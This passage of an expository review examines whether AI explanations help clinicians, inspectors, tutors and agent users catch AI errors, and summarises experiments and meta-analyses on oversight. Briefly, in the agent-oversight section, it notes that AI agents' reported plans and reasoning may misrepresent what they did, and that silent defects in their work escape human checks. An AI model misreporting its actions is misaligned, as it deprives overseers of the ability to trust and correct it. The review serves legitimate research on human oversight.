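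Each of these replies makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to refute, because almost any failure could mean that checking was too much work. A proper test would measure how long people take to check an answer with and without the explanation, then use the time saved to predict error recovery in a new experiment. Vasconcelos and colleagues came closest by registering their main predictions about effort before running the experiments, but they used mazes in which the explanation always exposed the error.

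## Experiments and workplace studies with professionals

Experiments with professionals only partly support the idea that explanations help the people who would use them at work catch an AI's errors, even if they often fail to help crowd workers. Lay users may miss errors because they know too little about the subject. A crowd worker can't tell whether a highlighted patch on an X-ray matters, but a physician knows that pneumonia affects the lungs and should be suspicious of a heatmap that highlights the collarbones.

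### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed short case descriptions of real patients whose breathing had failed. For each patient, they looked at an X-ray and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model rated the same three possibilities, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas it had used.

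Each clinician saw six AI predictions, three of them from deliberately biased models, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One biased model gave every patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help the clinicians recover from this decline.

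The heatmaps correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong parts of the image, but clinicians failed to interpret them properly. Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. Many may not have known what to look for, since 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Training might help, but this experiment did not test it. Clinicians also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern themselves.

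### Factory inspectors and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results. In two experiments, all participants saw the same AI score, but only some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, so the comparison isolates the heatmap's effect.

In the first, workers at a Siemens electronics factory had 35 minutes to sort 200 product images into faultless and defective, a task that closely matched their real job. They made 9,600 assessments in total, which implies 48 workers. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions, or abnormal spots, in 50 chest X-rays. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defective (or diseased) cases that people identified and the share of normal cases that they cleared.

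| Measure | Inspectors, score only | Inspectors, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The inspectors improved on every measure. Of those with heatmaps, 73.1% did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Both groups took about five seconds per image, so the heatmaps did not slow the inspectors down. This is strong evidence that an explanation can help people catch errors in a real job.

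The radiologists became more accurate too, but they overruled fewer of the AI's errors. Senoner and colleagues give no significance test for that drop, so it may be due to chance. The radiologists cleared 67.8% of healthy X-rays without heatmaps (2 × 79.1 − 90.4, from the first two rows of the table) and 77.2% with them (2 × 83.8 − 90.4). The heatmaps reduced false alarms but did not help radiologists find more lesions.

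The hypothesis that explanations help when they let people verify an answer could explain the difference. The factory showed its inspectors a picture of a faultless product next to each image. When a heatmap highlighted a spot, an inspector could compare the two and see whether a part was missing or the AI had flagged a speck of dust. A radiologist can't make the same comparison, because they have no picture of the same patient's lungs without disease.

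A heatmap also shows an inspector where to look, which could help even if it doesn't accurately reflect the model's reasoning. The experiment had no group that saw likely defects marked by another method, so it cannot show that information about the AI's reasoning helped.

### Annotated brain scans

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 clinicians to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. They reviewed every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. With the annotations, clinicians were less likely to reject correct advice. Their performance and confidence also improved, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. The abstract does not mention a similar improvement in rejecting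 wrong advice.

*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the study. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were less experienced, and that the AI was wrong on 20% of scans. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. A clinician who would otherwise be right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) would then be right about 85% of the time (5.5 to 1). But the 1.84 figure compares annotated advice with no AI, so it includes the benefit of the AI's answer as well as any benefit from the annotations.

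Gaube and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct advice did more harm than accepting wrong advice. This is partly because the AI was usually right. It gave correct advice on 40 of the 50 scans and wrong advice on ten, so a clinician who rejects 10% of the correct advice gets four diagnoses wrong, while one who accepts 10% of the wrong advice gets one wrong. Accepting wrong advice would do more harm if the AI were less reliable.

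In a smaller experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% once they also saw a heatmap. The gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Several studies suggest that specialists benefit least from explanations. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) report in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* that internal medicine and emergency physicians became significantly more accurate with annotated advice. Radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast imaging study that also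 found a larger benefit for less experienced readers.

Specialists have less room to improve, which may fully explain why they gained less. All the advice in the 2023 X-ray study was also correct, so the study could not show whether the physicians who gained most would have noticed a mistake.

### Tutors who overruled good advice

Expertise can also lead people to reject advice they should accept. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Everyone first read guidelines that defined good praise as crediting the student's effort, not ability. GPT-4's advice was right on 16 of every 20 responses. Some of it came with written reasons, highlighted phrases or both.

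| What people saw | Tutors, all cases right | Tutors, right when the AI was wrong | Others, all cases right | Others, right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 48.4% | 71.4% | 46.4% |
| AI's answer only | 70.3% | 34.0% | 74.2% | 24.5% |
| Answer and reasons | 72.6% | 25.0% | 74.8% | 20.3% |
| Answer and highlights | 70.7% | 34.6% | 76.2% | 20.8% |
| Answer and both | 72.9% | 28.2% | 76.8% | 16.1% |

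When shown only the AI's answer, tutors rejected more of its wrong answers than the others did. But they also accepted less of its correct advice (about 79% against 87%, by our calculation from the table), so they were less accurate overall. Everyone would have been more accurate by copying the AI, which was right 80% of the time.

Written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept wrong answers. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, but both added time. Tutors spent 5.9 seconds on each case when they saw only the answer and 10.3 seconds when they also saw reasons.

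These results are limited evidence about expertise. Without AI, the tutors, who were 22 years old on average, did no better than the other participants, so their training gave them no measurable advantage on this task. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided which answers counted as right, and the two tutors sometimes disagreed. When participating tutors overruled "correct" advice, they may sometimes have had a reasonable difference of opinion.

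### Physicians and an AI that gradually failed

A system may work well for months and then start to malfunction. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI assistance. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

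Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they judged the recording. The others had to classify it first and could revise their judgment after seeing the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues had used this requirement, among other measures, to make lay users accept fewer wrong suggestions about meals.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help here. Accuracy across both groups fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. All of the AI's answers in the last block were wrong, so accuracy there was equivalent to error recovery. It was 64.6% for participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52.1% for those who formed their own view first.

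The unaided accuracy of the physicians who judged first showed no significant decline, but their confidence in those judgments fell, and many then switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, although the AI had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. After the experiment, six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed this.

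Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI because of its advertised accuracy. Nobody in the experiment received explanations of the AI's answers, so we can't tell from it whether explanations would have exposed the malfunction. Schlicker and colleagues list explanations and indicators of uncertainty as cues that might help.

Other researchers still recommend that clinicians commit to a view first. An August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* suggests that this may reduce overreliance, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. But it can also lead clinicians to use the AI's advice too little. In *Calibrating Reliance*, more than 300 medical professionals judged knee scans, heart traces and other cases before seeing an AI's advice. The advice raised their average accuracy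 by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring it when they should have used it was a bigger problem than overreliance. Some may have been reluctant to change an answer they had already committed to.

### What test cases leave out

All these experiments simplify the work to measure it. Participants in the heart-sound study sat in a quiet place and could replay each recording as often as they liked. On a ward, a physician may be tired, short of time and responsible for several other patients. These conditions would probably make an explanation less useful, because reading it takes time.

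Other differences could make real oversight better than the experiments suggest. A physician who doubts an AI's reading of a heart sound can examine the patient, check the blood pressure or ask a colleague, whereas the participants had only a recording and a one-line description. Clinicians are also legally and morally responsible for real patients, which might make them check more carefully or make them afraid of overruling a system that turns out to be right.

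Most experiments also last less than an hour. Over months, people could learn where a system tends to fail, which they could not learn from any single explanation. They could also stop checking a system that is nearly always right and lose the skills needed to notice a mistake. The laboratory results do not show which effect is stronger.

Results can be very different in ordinary hospital use. Savage and colleagues at the University of Maryland followed the introduction of an AI for detecting bleeding in the skull, the same task as in the annotated-scan experiment. They examined 9,954 scans from 2021 and found that AI assistance neither significantly improved radiologists' accuracy nor sped up their reports, according to EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*

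Several differences in design could explain why the AI helped in the experiment but not in the hospital. Most participants in the experiment were not radiologists, and novices had more to gain. In the hospital, radiologists working alone outperformed the AI alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, so they had little to gain from its advice. Experimenters also choose their scans, whereas a hospital has to read whatever comes in. The two studies also used different AI systems. Savage and colleagues tested AI assistance as a whole, so their result is not evidence about explanations in particular.

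Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 argument by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that clinicians can protect patients from AI errors only if they have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. Even a perfect explanation could add only to their knowledge. It would take some of their time to read, and it would not give them authority or a way to intervene.

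### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied people overseeing an AI system as part of an ordinary job. The system was a chat assistant that helped 159 students with exercises for a university statistics course. Eight tutors, who also taught classes and graded homework, each had to read at least five of its conversations a week and write feedback on its behaviour. That minimum would cover about a quarter of the conversations if every student had just one a week.

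The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the work repetitive, and one eventually did not want to read any more. Another complained that the work was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students, not to review an AI. As the term went on, oversight came up less and less in the weekly meetings.

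The tutors' biggest concern in the first workshop was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. It mostly didn't, because the lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before letting it change an assistant that students were using. The researchers used the feedback once, in week nine, to rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

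At the same time, they changed the tutors' software to let tutors choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later, message students directly and receive comments on their feedback. Most tutors liked being able to choose conversations, and sharing created what one called "a sense of community". In the questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software cannot make up for a system in which overseers' corrections have no visible effect.

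The tutors also disagreed about what counted as a fault. One said that a problem in one conversation could look like its opposite in the next, and another said that tutors did not know how the AI was ultimately supposed to behave. Several wanted to understand the AI better. But an explanation of why the assistant gave a particular hint would not have shown them whether the hint was too revealing, or what would happen if they objected to it.

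Faas and colleagues studied eight tutors on one course, a small sample in a low-risk setting that cannot represent oversight in general. They examined the tutors' experience of the work but not how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, and they didn't compare tutors who had explanations with tutors who had none. A workplace trial could make that comparison by showing explanations to randomly chosen users, or in randomly chosen weeks, and counting how many known errors people corrected with and without them.

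### Overseeing AI agents at work

AI agents are systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages, so overseeing one involves more than accepting or rejecting a single answer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who use agents lack both the means and the practice to check them properly. Their position paper draws on existing research and does not report a new experiment.

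An AI agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and some of this material may misrepresent what the agent did or why. The agent may also stop repeatedly to ask for permission. To answer each request well, the user has to remember the goal, understand the current step and foresee its consequences, all while doing their own work. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

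Bainbridge described a paradox in 1983 in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues draw on this paradox to argue that a developer who rarely writes code will become worse at spotting mistakes in an agent's code. They also warn that developers of AI systems may use people's careless approvals as training data, creating a feedback loop. Their remedies include pausing deliberately before important steps, rotating overseers to keep them alert, and regularly practising the task without AI.

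Mitchell and colleagues have stronger evidence that people struggle to keep up with agents than that overseeing agents erodes people's skills. They cite reports from people who already have the first problem, but some of their evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Research has not yet shown how much overseeing agents erodes the ability to oversee them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI systems in real settings.

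*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) measured whether people caught an agent's mistakes. Its 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. The number of defects they found varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

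Suppose an agent writes a billing program that calculates every charge correctly except those for customers who join on the last day of a month. A user could run it for ten ordinary customers, see ten correct bills and feel they had checked it. A clear and faithful account of how the agent wrote the program might not change their mind. They would be more likely to find the fault if the agent listed the kinds of dates nobody had tested.

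## Pooled results on trust, reliance and accuracy

The experiments in the last two sections had conflicting results, and many had only a few dozen participants. A meta-analysis combines such experiments by converting each result to a common scale and calculating a weighted average. Several meta-analyses now cover explanations, but they use different comparison groups and so measure different effects.

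### How a meta-analysis works

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as test scores or the share of defects found. To compare them, researchers often use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average):

g = [(average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation] × [1 − 3 / (4N − 9)]

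Here N is the total number of participants, and the second bracket corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate differences. Suppose 20 people with explanations average 74%, 20 people without them average 70%, and the standard deviation is 10 points. The difference is 0.4 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.39. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the standard deviation were 20 points, the same four-point gain would give a g of about 0.2. We therefore can't tell from g alone how many more answers people get right.

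Larger experiments usually get more weight in the average because chance affects them less. But results also vary because the experiments differ. One might test a heatmap with factory inspectors, and another a written rationale with crowd workers. The statistic I² estimates how much of the variation among results comes from something other than chance in who took part. When it is high, the average may be a poor guide to any one case. If explanations raised performance by 0.8 in five large experiments and lowered it by 0.6 in five equally large ones, the average would be 0.1, which is far from the result of any of the ten.

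### Explanations and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable AI systems were and how much people trusted them. This means that about 4% of the variation in trust goes along with explainability. If both followed a bell curve, about 56% of people with a more explainable system than average would also have above-average trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The relationship varied a great deal between studies (I² = 78%). The article calls the correlation both "moderate" and "weak", but on the scale it cites, anything below 0.3 is weak.

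The correlation does not show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may find its explanations clearer. Trust can also come from things other than explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that showed residents their carbon footprints. The residents trusted the tool mostly because they believed researchers, not a company, had made it, and detailed breakdowns of the calculations made little difference.

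Trust also means different things in different studies. Sixty of the 90 measured it with surveys and questionnaires, and the questions in such surveys vary widely. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists some about trust in AI generally, some about one system, and one about whether people trusted the AI to grade injuries correctly. Another study asked people whether they trusted the system because it provided interpretations of its results. That wording assumes that explanations increase trust, which a study of explanations should be testing.

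Even a strong effect on trust would not necessarily help, since doctors who trusted the scanner-mark classifier more would misdiagnose more patients at hospital C. Atf and Lewis therefore advise developers to focus on making systems trustworthy, which they can control, and to worry less about raising trust. To find out whether explanations help people trust the right systems, researchers would need to measure how explanations affect trust in good and bad systems separately, because a single correlation combines the two effects.

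### The same advice with and without explanations

The most direct test of explanations compares people who get the AI's advice with an explanation to people who get the advice alone. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started with 393 articles but found only nine with suitable data. Across eleven comparisons of this kind, with 999 observations in total, explanations had an average effect on accuracy of 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30), which was not a significant benefit.

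Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74, the range where the true effect would probably lie in a similar new study. An explanation in a new setting could therefore do moderate harm or moderate good, even though the average effect is close to zero.

Explained advice had an effect of 0.59 compared with no AI help, but that figure includes the value of the AI's answer itself. One of the nine articles, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), points out that without a group that saw only the AI's predictions, its results would have seemed to show that explanations improved decisions.

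The pooled results also depend on what counts as an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence scores. Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments to isolate the effect of explanations, but they showed a confidence score to everyone who had AI help. By Schemmer and colleagues' definition, nobody received advice without an explanation, so the experiments contributed to the 0.59 but not to the 0.07.

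*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools results from 27 articles. In the comparison with unexplained advice, which included 7,706 participants, explanations improved task performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

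These averages do not separate catching errors from accepting more right answers. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the gain came from accepting more right answers.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked more broadly whether people and AI do better together than apart. They collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. (One experiment can produce several effect sizes, for example by testing several kinds of advice.) They measured the combination's gain over people alone and over whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

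| Experiments | Effect sizes | Gain over people alone (g) | Gain over the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| AI gave an explanation | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI gave no explanation | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| AI was better alone | 249 | 0.73 | −0.53 |
| People were better alone | 121 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. Whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered much more.

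Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also judge well when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice.

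They conclude that researchers may want to spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In one, an AI classified the images on which its predicted accuracy was higher than a person's and passed the rest to people. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone.

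But the result on explanations is weaker than it looks. Heterogeneity between experiments was high (I² was 94% for the gain over people alone and 98% for the gain over the better of people or AI alone), so explanations could have helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on features such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. They also compared experiments with explanations to separate experiments without them, which is less direct than the comparison by Schemmer and colleagues.

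### The 2026 update on generative AI

In October 2026, the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an analysis of experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The analysis covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

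People working with AI improved more over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues report no such difference for the gain over the better of people alone and AI alone.

This does not show that explanations caused the larger gain, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Suppose law students score 50% alone and 70% with a chatbot that explains its answers, while in another experiment doctors score 80% alone and 85% with a model that only names a diagnosis. The gain is 20 points with explanations and 5 without. But the students might also have reached 70% if the chatbot had given the same answers without explanations, which would mean the explanations added nothing. Neither experiment tested this, because both compared people with AI to people without it.

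Other differences could have a similar effect. For example, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. If experiments with explanations used fewer crowd workers, explanations would appear to help even if they did nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so they could not tell such influences apart. They call these analyses exploratory and recommend following them up with controlled experiments.

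They also did not correct for the number of features they examined, and each added comparison makes a chance finding more likely. This is probably a smaller problem than the differences between experiments, which such a correction would not address. A p-value of 0.002 would stay below 0.05 even after a strict correction for 24 comparisons.

Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The automated method could also introduce errors. When a model from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers, its decisions matched 90% of those based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full texts, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers' own checks used similarly small samples.

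### When heatmaps help

Averages across all kinds of explanation can hide what a particular kind is good for. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar highlighting on images. Of the 47 that included a group without heatmaps, 26 found some benefit, 14 found some harm and 33 found no effect on at least one measure or in at least one condition. The counts total more than 47 because one study could report several outcomes. They also don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

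The task explained more of the disagreement than the method used to make the heatmap. Heatmaps were most consistently useful for finding faults in a model, such as reliance on an irrelevant part of the image. They rarely helped people classify medical scans or images of everyday objects. One apparent exception compared people who had heatmaps with random guessing, a very weak baseline. Heatmaps did help people learn to tell similar categories apart, such as closely related species, when used as feedback during training.

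Similar tasks could also produce different results. In three studies by one team, people had to predict a model's answers. Heatmaps helped them when the model had a bias and when it correctly told two similar kinds of leaf apart. But heatmaps did not help people predict when the model would confuse two similar species of fox, probably because the heatmaps looked almost the same whether the model was right or wrong.

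Müller found that heatmaps helped people judge the model mostly when it was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when the model was right. Developers looking for faults are judging the model, while a radiologist reading a scan is judging the image. Evidence that heatmaps help developers find errors therefore does not show that they help radiologists catch them. Several of the studies found that heatmaps made people agree with the model more often without making them more accurate.

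### How the choice of measure can reverse a verdict

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI when they should, and found three competing ways of scoring the same decision. Suppose a person first gives a wrong answer, sees the AI's right answer and switches to it. This counts as appropriate reliance under the approach used in ten of the experiments. It counts as correct AI reliance under the approach used in another ten, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. Under the approach used in the other two, it counts as "beneficial over-reliance".

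The differences are substantive, as an invented example shows. People answer 100 yes-or-no questions, see the AI's answers and then make a final choice. At first, they are right on 60 questions and the AI is right on 80. They disagree on 40 questions, of which the AI is right on 30 and the people on 10. People never change an answer when the AI agrees with them. Without explanations, they switch to the AI's answer on 15 of the 30 questions where it alone is right and 2 of the 10 where it alone is wrong. With explanations, they switch on 24 and 6.

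| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Did explanations help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's | 77% | 90% | Unclear |
| Final answers that are right | 73% | 78% | Yes |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | 50% | 80% | Yes |
| Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong | 80% | 40% | No |
| AI errors that people avoided (error recovery) | 40% | 20% | No |

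In this example, explanations improved final accuracy but worsened error recovery, so a researcher could correctly report that they improved decisions or that they made oversight worse, depending on which was measured. The result also depends on the comparison group. With explanations, people scored 18 points more than they did alone, 5 points more than with unexplained advice and 2 points less than the AI alone. Real experiments have the same ambiguity. In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, explained advice looks like a large gain over no AI help but no gain over the AI's answer alone.

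The harm each mistake does can also affect whether explanations help overall. In the invented example, explanations led to nine more right answers where the AI was right and four fewer where it was wrong. If a mistake where the AI was wrong did more than 2.25 times as much harm as one where it was right, the explanations would do more harm than good despite the higher accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point in their 2024 analysis, that in fields such as radiology it may be worth keeping people involved even if they lower average accuracy, provided they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

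To separate these outcomes, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the AI. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, people answered first and then saw the advice. But answering first can change how people use advice, and Buçinca and colleagues used it as one of their ways to reduce overreliance. Results from such experiments may therefore not apply to workplaces where the AI's answer is on the screen from the start.
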